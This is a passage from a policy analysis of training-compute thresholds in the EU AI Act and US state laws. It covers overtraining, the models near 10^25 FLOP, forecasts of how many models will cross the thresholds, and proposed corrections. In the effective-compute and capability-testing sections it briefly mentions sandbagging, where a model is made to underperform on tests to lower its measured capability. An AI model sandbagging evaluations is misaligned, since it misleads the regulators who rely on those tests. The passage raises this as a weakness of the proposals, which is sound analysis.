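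Some models satisfy the inequality but should still be regulated. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 2 × 10^24 on rollouts that teach it nothing, the rollouts put it over the EU's threshold. But if it is one of the best models of its day, its capability is reason enough to regulate it.

A model trained inefficiently can still be capable. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. It was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some of its compute may have achieved little, but Grok 4 was still roughly level with the leading models, so regulating it is not a mistake.

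Conversely, a weak model can be above a threshold even if none of its training compute was wasted. Inflection-2, an early rival to GPT-4, took about 10^25 FLOP to train. It is far behind today's best models, mainly because the field has advanced since it was trained.

The capability standard also depends on the law. It is much higher at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold than at 10^23. California and New York don't set one, so an estimate for those states has to use a standard from another source.

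### How far overtraining reaches

Rearranging C ≈ 6 · N · D gives the number of training tokens a model needs to reach each threshold.

| Parameters | Tokens to reach 10^23 | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 28,000 trillion |
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 208 trillion | 2,080 trillion |
| 70 billion | 0.24 trillion | 24 trillion | 238 trillion |
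| 405 billion | 0.04 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Model C in the European Commission's annex trained on 36 trillion tokens, while SmolLM3 used 11 trillion and Llama 3 about 15 trillion. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on Model C's dataset would use more than 10^25 FLOP, but an 8-billion-parameter model would need almost six times as much data to reach that level. Grok 4 may have trained on more than 36 trillion tokens.

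The next table shows what a developer with 36 trillion tokens could do at each threshold. The last column gives the highest counted total at which the model's loss-matched compute is still below the threshold. Above that total, overtraining on this much data can't explain why the model is covered.

| Threshold | Smallest model that reaches it | Counted / loss-matched compute for that model | Highest total that overtraining can explain |
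|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.46 billion parameters | about 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 46 billion parameters | 3.3 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 463 billion parameters | 1.2 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Overtraining can therefore inflate a count enormously at the lowest threshold, moderately at 10^25 FLOP and very little at 10^26, because the compute-optimal dataset grows with the compute budget. At 10^26 FLOP it is about 16 trillion tokens, and 36 trillion is only about twice that.

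These figures extrapolate well beyond the data to which Besiroglu and colleagues fitted their constants, and the limits at the two higher thresholds could be too low. The formula is also meant for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many large models now use only some of them.

### The models closest to 10^25

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch couldn't confidently rule them out. It didn't count versions of the same base model separately. The list doesn't include the newest models of 2026, but those are unlikely to be just above the threshold.

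Nine of the 33 were within a factor of two of it.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Main basis for the estimate | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure | High-precision |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4 | Low-precision |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Model size and data | Low-precision |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost | Low-precision |
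| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Model size and data | High-precision |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Model size and data | High-precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Model size and data | High-precision |

Nemotron-4 was not overtrained. It has 340 billion parameters, and its total training compute implies about 8.8 trillion training tokens, or 26 per parameter. That ratio is close to the optimum, and the model's loss-matched compute is only 2% lower than its counted compute.

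The two models whose training compute was estimated from benchmark scores can't help answer the question. If a developer had wasted half its compute, the model would score lower and this method would give a lower compute estimate, which would hide the waste. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores relate to compute.

That leaves six possible cases. Without the compute spent on overtraining, a model counted at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would drop below the threshold if its developer had used about three times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. At 1.2 × 10^25, it would take about four times. Many developers use far more than that, so some of the six may well be above the threshold because of overtraining. The two Inflection models may not be above it. The reported total for Inflection-2 is right at the threshold, and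 Inflection said Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI works out as 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised that figure because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2.

The uncertainty in the compute estimates is larger than the effect of this compute. In Epoch AI's wider database, even estimates with the most confident label have a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. For an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25, that interval runs from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25. None of the nine models is certain to be regulated, either, since some developers may not offer their models in the EU and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

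### Do the models above the threshold perform better?

A proper test would compare models just above and just below 10^25 FLOP, for example by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). There seems to be no published comparison of models around the threshold.

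A check that Epoch AI ran on its own method gives a partial answer. Epoch AI took models with known training compute and estimated that compute from their benchmark scores, without using the true figure. The estimate is a rough measure of capability, because it is the compute a model with those scores would be expected to have used.

| Model | Actual FLOP | FLOP implied by its scores |
|---|---|---|
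| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 |

Llama 3 8B scored like a model trained with half its compute, as expected from overtraining. But Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were below the threshold and scored like models well above it. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so no single row is strong evidence. Still, whether a model falls just above or just below 10^25 is a poor guide to how good it is.

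Epoch AI also counts compute differently from the EU. It says its totals leave out synthetic data generation, which the EU counts if the data is private. Qwen2.5 72B would need another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 27% of its total, to reach the threshold. The phi-4 project used about 25% as much compute to generate data as it did for pre-training. If Qwen's developers had done the same, the model's total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the threshold. An outsider could easily miss a model that crossed the threshold this way.

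### Models near the other two thresholds

Epoch AI's list has only two models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is also above it. Both Grok models would stay above the threshold even if three quarters of their compute had added nothing. The figure for Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Wasted compute could have put Opus 4 over the threshold, but it was a leading model when Anthropic released it, so regulating it isn't over-inclusion.

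Far more models are near 10^23. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number above that threshold at 324 or more in May 2025. Some, like Models C and G in the Commission's annex, have heavily inflated compute counts. But the threshold is meant to cover small models like these, which can usually do a range of language tasks. So inflated counts are probably most common near 10^23, but strict over-inclusion may be rare.

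One developer recently published its calculation under the annex. *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger of two models and 1.6 × 10^23 for the smaller. The smaller model took about 35,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which implies that they ran at about 56% of their peak speed. If the developer had assumed 30%, as it did for some short fine-tuning jobs, its estimate for the smaller model would have been 8.5 × 10^22, below the threshold. The developer also counted a "trial" that used 4% of the total compute for an earlier model. If the developer learned from the trial but used nothing from it in the model, the guidelines would have let the developer leave it out.

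The training-data summaries that providers must publish give a rough sign of how many models the EU's general duties reach in practice. In August 2026, AIAL, a research group on AI accountability, had assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). That is far fewer than 324, partly because older models have another year to comply.

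### What forecasters expected

The number of models above a fixed threshold should grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, up from about 30 in April 2025. For 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81, up from about 2.

They built the forecast in three steps:

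1. They projected the total compute used for AI, which grows by about 4.1 times a year in their median case.
2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to other uses, such as research experiments and serving users.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

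The forecast doesn't directly give the number of regulated models. Some models will never be offered in the EU, and companies that modify models could also have duties. The database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones. The rules could also discourage developers from releasing models above a threshold.

Epoch AI's short-term forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP was higher. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. For 2030, its median was 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528.

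It's hard to tell how accurate these forecasts have been. If Kumar and Manning's numbers grew at a steady percentage rate, there would be about 50 to 80 models above 10^25 by now and about 8 to 13 above 10^26. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. That fits the 10^25 forecast reasonably well.

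The number of models above 10^26 FLOP may have grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected. Only three have public names and compute estimates, although companies may have trained others without disclosing the compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. Epoch AI's low scenario of about 10 models now looks more plausible than its median of 30.

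Better data would settle much of this question. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute they used for each model and could publish it right away.

### An estimate for each practice

Kumar and Manning's model can also be used to estimate how many models each practice pushes over a threshold. They found that models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of training compute contains roughly the same number of models. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, so each tenfold range should get about 15 a year.

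If a practice multiplies every model's total by f, the number of extra models it carries over a threshold each year is then about

15 × log10(f)

The table applies this to the factors found for each practice. The EU counts, or probably counts, the practices in the first four rows toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The practices in the last two rows are mostly or entirely exempt.

| Practice | Factor by which it raises the total | Counted in the EU at 10^25? | Extra models a year if counted |
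|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.07 (Llama 3.1 405B) to 3.3 (46 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens) | Yes | 0.4 to 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.04 (R1-Zero) to 2 or more (Composer 1.5) | Yes | 0.3 to 4.5 or more |
| Five small updates | 1.8 (worked example) | Probably | 4 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.25 (phi-4) | Yes | 1.5 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 1.5 (OLMo) to 10 (OpenAI) | Mostly not | 3 to 15 |
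| Recomputation | up to 1.33 | No | up to 2 |

Experiments would have the largest effect, but their exemption removes most of it. Merging complete models could raise a compute total even more, though there is little sign that developers merge large ones. Reinforcement learning also adds to the count, but it often adds a lot of capability, so only part of its effect is over-inclusion.

Suppose that overtraining raises the typical total near 10^25 by half, and synthetic data raises the result by another quarter. Together they multiply the total by about 1.9, which would put about four extra models a year over the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that an average of about 37 new models a year will pass the threshold, so low-value compute would account for roughly one in nine of them.

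Both typical factors are guesses, because nobody has measured them across the industry. The estimate also depends on the number of models near the frontier. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, between 3 and 56 models are within a factor of ten of the largest run. Using those numbers instead of 15 would give anywhere from less than one to about 15 extra models a year.

The capability condition probably doesn't reduce the estimate much at the 10^25 threshold. The largest known run used 50 times that much compute, so most new models near the threshold are well behind the best. The condition reduces the estimate a lot at 10^26, because some of the best models of 2026 are near or below that threshold.

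### The threshold is getting old

The EU settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The largest model in Kumar and Manning's data for that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Grok 4 was trained with 50 times the threshold.

Many more models are probably regulated because the threshold is old than because of low-value compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's list already had 33 models in mid-2025, which is 13 to 23 too many by that standard. If Kumar and Manning's median is right, the excess will be at least 145 by the end of 2028, though many of those models will have been withdrawn by then.

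The two errors also reinforce each other. When 10^25 was close to the frontier, a developer had to build one of the world's largest models to reach it and could waste little compute. Now a mid-sized model can reach the threshold if it is trained on enough data. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change.

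### Capable models below the thresholds

Named examples are easier to find for the opposite error, under-inclusion. DeepSeek's R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models when it came out in January 2025. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed, the chip-hours reported for its base model come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning added little to that. R1's training compute was therefore less than half the EU's threshold, unless DeepSeek used a lot of compute on private synthetic data that it hasn't reported.

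GPT-5 appears to be a similar case at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's statement is stronger evidence because it comes from the developer. According to a comment under backslashN's post, some models at or below the threshold pushed the frontier of capabilities. Duties in California and New York that apply only above the threshold would not cover those models.

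When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to the article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers. Reasoning training and distillation have since weakened the link between training compute and capability. Some improvements don't involve training, so a training compute threshold can't capture them. Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model far better at programming by giving it tools.

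A compute threshold can also miss specialised models. Training ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk, because the Act allows this for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Whether ESM3 is general-purpose enough for these rules is open to dispute.

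Nobody has counted the models in this group either, but the known examples include some of the most capable models of their time. The possible cases of inflated counts at 10^25, by contrast, are mostly older models that few people would now call dangerous.

In the EU, the provider of a weak model above 10^25 FLOP has extra work until the Commission accepts a challenge, while the provider of a capable model below the threshold has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission designates the model. California and New York have no way to correct either error.

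## Correcting a count that overstates capability

Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model should be exempt from the systemic-risk duties even though its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. This is the only correction already in force at that threshold, and it depends on the model's abilities and leaves the compute count unchanged. Proposed corrections would discount some of the compute, move the threshold or rely more on testing.

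### Contesting the presumption in the EU

A provider whose count is inflated would naturally argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities because it doesn't match the most advanced models. It makes this argument in the notification that reports the model's compute. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises providers to include details that affect capability, such as the number of parameters and training examples, the data processing, and the expected tool use and context length. The numbers of parameters and training examples are enough to show that a model is overtrained, although the Commission's guidelines don't mention overtraining.

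The provider may have to notify the regulator before training starts, when it has no model to test. Erben and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to argue that the count overstates capability, and suggest comparing the planned design with existing models. Overtraining is one of the easier cases, because the loss formula needs only the model's planned size and the planned amount of data. A provider can't similarly predict that a round of reinforcement learning will achieve nothing.

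The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute count exceeds the threshold. An inflated count can therefore both trigger the presumption and make it harder to rebut. Safety measures don't help rebut it, because the Commission believes that a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards address.

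The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission decides, and the guidelines set no deadline. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A provider that ignored the duties because it expected a decision in its favour would take a considerable risk.

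Before rejecting an argument, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. The provider's duties apply from the time the model meets the condition, and they continue if the Commission rejects the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but they still apply to the earlier period. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, which a large update could easily cause, or if it learns that its evidence was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

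The procedure is less useful for a model that was advanced when its provider notified the Commission and has since fallen behind. The guidelines tie the argument to the notification and don't explain how to raise it later. If the Commission designated a model under its separate criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but this option doesn't cover models classified because of their compute.

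No provider seems to have said publicly that it has used Article 52(2). Some may have used it privately, since the guidelines describe a reasoned decision sent to the provider, with no commitment to publish it.

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If only about four models a year cross the threshold because of low-value compute, the unit could probably examine each one. But if every provider of a mid-ranking model filed a challenge, the unit could receive nearly one new case a year per staff member.

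### The American revenue test

California and New York have no equivalent procedure. SB 53's revenue test, like New York's, only reduces the duties of smaller companies. A frontier developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A small company with an excellent model therefore has lighter duties than a large company with a poor one, and a large company gets no relief when its compute count overstates its model's capability.

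*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggested that, under the earlier federal rules, a company should be able to relax its security measures if it could show that its model was below a certain level of capability or otherwise safe enough. Neither state law includes such an option.

### How the other proposals compare

A correction should bring the rules closer to what models can do. Regulators need to be able to check it, and developers shouldn't be able to exploit it easily. The table gives a rough judgement of each proposal on these criteria.

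| Proposal | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for overtraining | Medium | Low | Low |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Low | Medium |
| Ignoring items under 20% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Itemised reports | Indirect benefit | Medium | Medium to high |
| Separate cost threshold | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Mixed | High | Medium |
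| Threshold that follows the largest run | Mixed | Medium | Low to medium |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Regulating companies | Low | High | Medium |

### A discount for overtraining

The most direct correction would replace a model's counted compute with its loss-matched compute, the amount a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss. This would cut the total for an extreme case like Model C by a factor of 30 or more.

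The discount would be hard to calculate reliably, because it depends heavily on the constants in the loss formula. A regulator could measure the loss instead of predicting it, but it would need to test every model on the same text. Small errors would also matter, since an error of 0.01 in the loss near 10^25 FLOP changes the loss-matched compute by a factor of about 1.8.

It would also give developers an odd incentive. Suppose the EU applied its 10^25 threshold to loss-matched compute, and a developer had 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training. The table compares two ways to use that compute, calculated with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

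| | Compute-optimal model | Overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 450 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 7.4 trillion | 33.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 16 | 333 |
| Counted compute | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Predicted loss | 1.901 | 1.913 |
| Loss-matched compute | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Operations per token in use | 9 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |

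The overtrained model would fall below the threshold, although the typical probability it gives to the correct next token is only about 1.2% lower than the larger model's. It would also use less than a quarter of the compute to run, so its users could make 4.5 attempts at a problem with the compute the larger model needs for one. If the larger model solved a problem half the time, the smaller one could match that rate by succeeding on about 14% of its attempts, provided the attempts were independent and users could recognise a correct answer.

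The discount would therefore reward developers for making a model that is nearly as capable but much easier to use at scale. They already have a commercial reason to do this, and the rule would give them another by exempting them from safety duties.

A simpler discount based only on the token-to-parameter ratio would be easier to check, but developers could game it even more easily. Suppose a regulator halved the count for any model with more than 200 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 19 trillion training tokens would count as 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer trained it on another 2 trillion tokens, the count would fall to 6.3 × 10^24 because the ratio would rise from 190 to 210.

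Mixture-of-experts models would also be a problem, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If the rule counted only active parameters, a model with 100 billion active parameters and a trillion in total would get the same discount as an ordinary 100-billion-parameter model, even though the parameters it doesn't use for one token can still store knowledge for others.

### Effective compute

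Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and uses a new method that is twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. Heim and Koessler say companies can use this measure to decide when to test a model under their safety policies, and cite policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The measure suits this use well because a company can compare a new model with its own earlier ones and has all the data it needs.

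A threshold based on benchmark scores appeals to regulators mainly because it could correct compute counts that overstate capability as well as those that understate it. Judging by Epoch AI's check of its own method, such a threshold would have lowered Llama 3 8B's total and put Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP.

But effective compute is only as reliable as the performance measure used to calculate it. If regulators use loss, it has the same problems as loss-matched compute. If they use benchmarks, they have to choose the tests, decide when to run them and specify which prompting methods a developer may use. They would then convert a test score into operations, when they could use the score directly.

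Heim and Koessler also point out that nobody can measure effective compute before development, and that checking it may require access to a company's methods. A company could underperform on purpose to lower its total. They call the measure promising for research but recommend against using it in regulation for now.

### Leaving out smaller items

Some proposals would exclude compute that is a small share of the total. Under Erben and colleagues' 20% allowance, providers would certify that their untracked techniques together stayed within the limit, without giving a figure for each. Because the limit applies to the combined amount, providers couldn't avoid it by splitting a large item into many small ones.

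This is a poor way to correct for low-value compute, though it would save paperwork. Overtraining is part of the main run and would still count in full. Short rounds of reinforcement learning are among the items most likely to fall under the 20% limit, and they can be very productive, as R1-Zero's was. If providers left such items out of the total as well as the detailed records, the count would become a worse guide to capability. Providers would also need a rough estimate of the items to know they were under the limit.

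Heim and Koessler went further and recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning used little compute in 2024, and developers often repeat it many times on the same base model. But they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Some developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so leaving it out would also remove a much larger share of the operations from the count.

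An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used for synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Unused data does inflate the count, but the second claim doesn't always hold, since the SYNTH team published its chip-hours for data generation. Excluding all synthetic data would also leave out the compute behind useful data, so it would be more accurate to count only the compute used to generate samples that reach the model. A developer could still overstate how much data it had discarded.

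### Itemised reports and cost thresholds

Itemised reports would show what the count includes but wouldn't change it. Casper and colleagues compare them to the financial reports that companies send to regulators, and suggest that regulators publish templates and acceptable margins of error.

This would be especially useful alongside Article 52(2). For the student model in the synthetic-data example, a report could show that about nine tenths of the total compute was used to generate text that the developer threw away. The Commission could then ask how much the selection had improved the remaining text. A company could still mislabel work, but it would have to do so consistently across reports, and an auditor could compare the reports with chip records.

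Casper and colleagues also want regulators to set separate thresholds for money and compute, so that exceeding either one would trigger duties. They worry that a developer could otherwise choose whichever resource the law ignored. Generated data needs a lot of compute but can be cheap, while human-written data can cost a lot without using any compute.

If exceeding either threshold triggers duties, a second threshold can only bring more models under the law. It can't exempt a model whose compute count overstates its capability. Requiring a model to exceed both thresholds would exempt some models but reopen the loophole that Casper and colleagues want to close. In any case, an hour of chip time costs the same whether it is spent on overtraining or productive training.

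Costs are also harder to define. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with roughly $7 million, but ask whether a total should include salaries and experiments. They report that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so $7 million would buy about 2.5 times as many operations after three years. A fixed cost threshold would therefore rise when measured in FLOP, but far more slowly than the largest training runs have grown.

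### A higher or moving threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so regulators can focus on a manageable number of frontier models. The higher threshold would be as easy to check as the current one and would exclude many ordinary older models. Overtraining also inflates counts much less at that scale.

The main drawback of a 10^26 FLOP threshold is that it would miss more of the capable models. GPT-4.5 would probably fall below it, as would most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Anthropic. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate such models individually. But it would then have to designate some of the best models available, so designation could no longer be an occasional backup.

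A moving threshold would avoid repeated changes to the law. One version would set the threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. That run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. But inflated counts would affect this rule too. If half of Grok 4's compute had achieved nothing, that waste would have doubled the threshold for everyone else.

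Developers could also influence a moving threshold by choosing which runs to disclose. Suppose a company announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, which might exempt the company's other models. Basing the threshold on the overall trend in training compute would make this harder. Erben and colleagues also worry that developers couldn't plan a run if they didn't know which threshold would apply when it finished.

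Another option is to review the threshold regularly, which Casper and colleagues suggest doing every three or six months. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year but lean towards a permanent expert body that could respond at any time. They estimate that a six-month review period has to allow for training compute doubling between reviews. Developers could also time their releases around scheduled reviews, while a permanent body would be less predictable.

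Regulators don't agree on what the compute threshold should track, which affects whether it should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover models at a fixed level of capability, while growth in training compute is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the second aim, because it refers to the most advanced models without giving a date.

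### Testing after a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then use capability tests to decide which safety measures those models need. They think a crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger only modest duties, while more demanding duties should depend on better evidence. A developer might have to secure a large model while training it, but could drop some precautions if tests showed they were unnecessary.

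Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. In US ecological risk assessments, contamination above a certain concentration triggers a more detailed study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

This approach handles inflated counts best because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much each operation contributed. A model that crossed the threshold through discarded data or an unproductive update would need testing, but wouldn't necessarily face the same safety requirements as a leading model. The filter would also keep the early warning that compute provides before a model exists.

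The tests would be the weak point. A model may fail a task because the tester used the wrong prompt, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A developer that wants an exemption also has a reason to choose tests the model will do badly on, or to make it underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators would need access to the model and enough staff to run their own evaluations. Even good tests wouldn't catch a capable model below the initial compute threshold unless another trigger, such as its number of users, brought it to regulators' attention.

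The details of a capability test can also create loopholes. A draft rule would spare developers from repeating some safety work for a modified version of a model they had already assessed, provided the new version scored no higher on any of the relevant general benchmarks. The industry paper proposed requiring this in only a majority of six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long contexts, autonomy, and software engineering. A version that was much better at autonomy and software engineering could then still qualify by doing no better in the other four, unless another condition excluded it.

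The EU's system already resembles a filter followed by tests, since Article 52(2) can exempt weak models from the full duties. But it is stricter by default because those duties apply from the start. Heim and Koessler wanted the code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply, to vary the required safety measures according to test results. Weak models would then face lighter requirements even before the Commission had decided on a provider's challenge.

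### Regulating companies

Casper and colleagues mention that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of similar models instead of individual models, because a company may have many versions of one model and repeating the same assessment for each would be wasteful. They leave the details to others.

A company-level rule would avoid some accounting problems, such as how to divide the compute behind one private dataset among the models trained on it. If the trigger were revenue, regulators could check it against ordinary financial accounts. The rule would have to include affiliates and formal partners, or a company could avoid the rule by moving its most powerful model into a small subsidiary.

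But a company's size is weak evidence about any one of its models. Revenue could sensibly determine which companies must maintain safety staff and report incidents, while regulators would still need to assess each model for danger.

### Where the Commission's review stands

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission can do this without reopening the whole Act by adopting a delegated act, a legal instrument for changing details that the law leaves to the Commission.

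*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The industry paper also proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began that August, with capability tests as an optional alternative.

Researchers broadly agree that the threshold needs updating but disagree on what should replace it. According to Bertuzzi's 2025 article, experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already provides one, so they presumably wanted something broader or easier to use.

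The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. According to LexisNexis, the internal note from February 2026 made the threshold review a priority for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. That seems to be the latest public report on the review, and there is no clear sign of a new threshold as of late 2026.

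The note's order of priorities could be a problem if the Commission chooses 10^26 FLOP. Many leading models would then fall below the threshold, and the Commission would need clear criteria for designating them.
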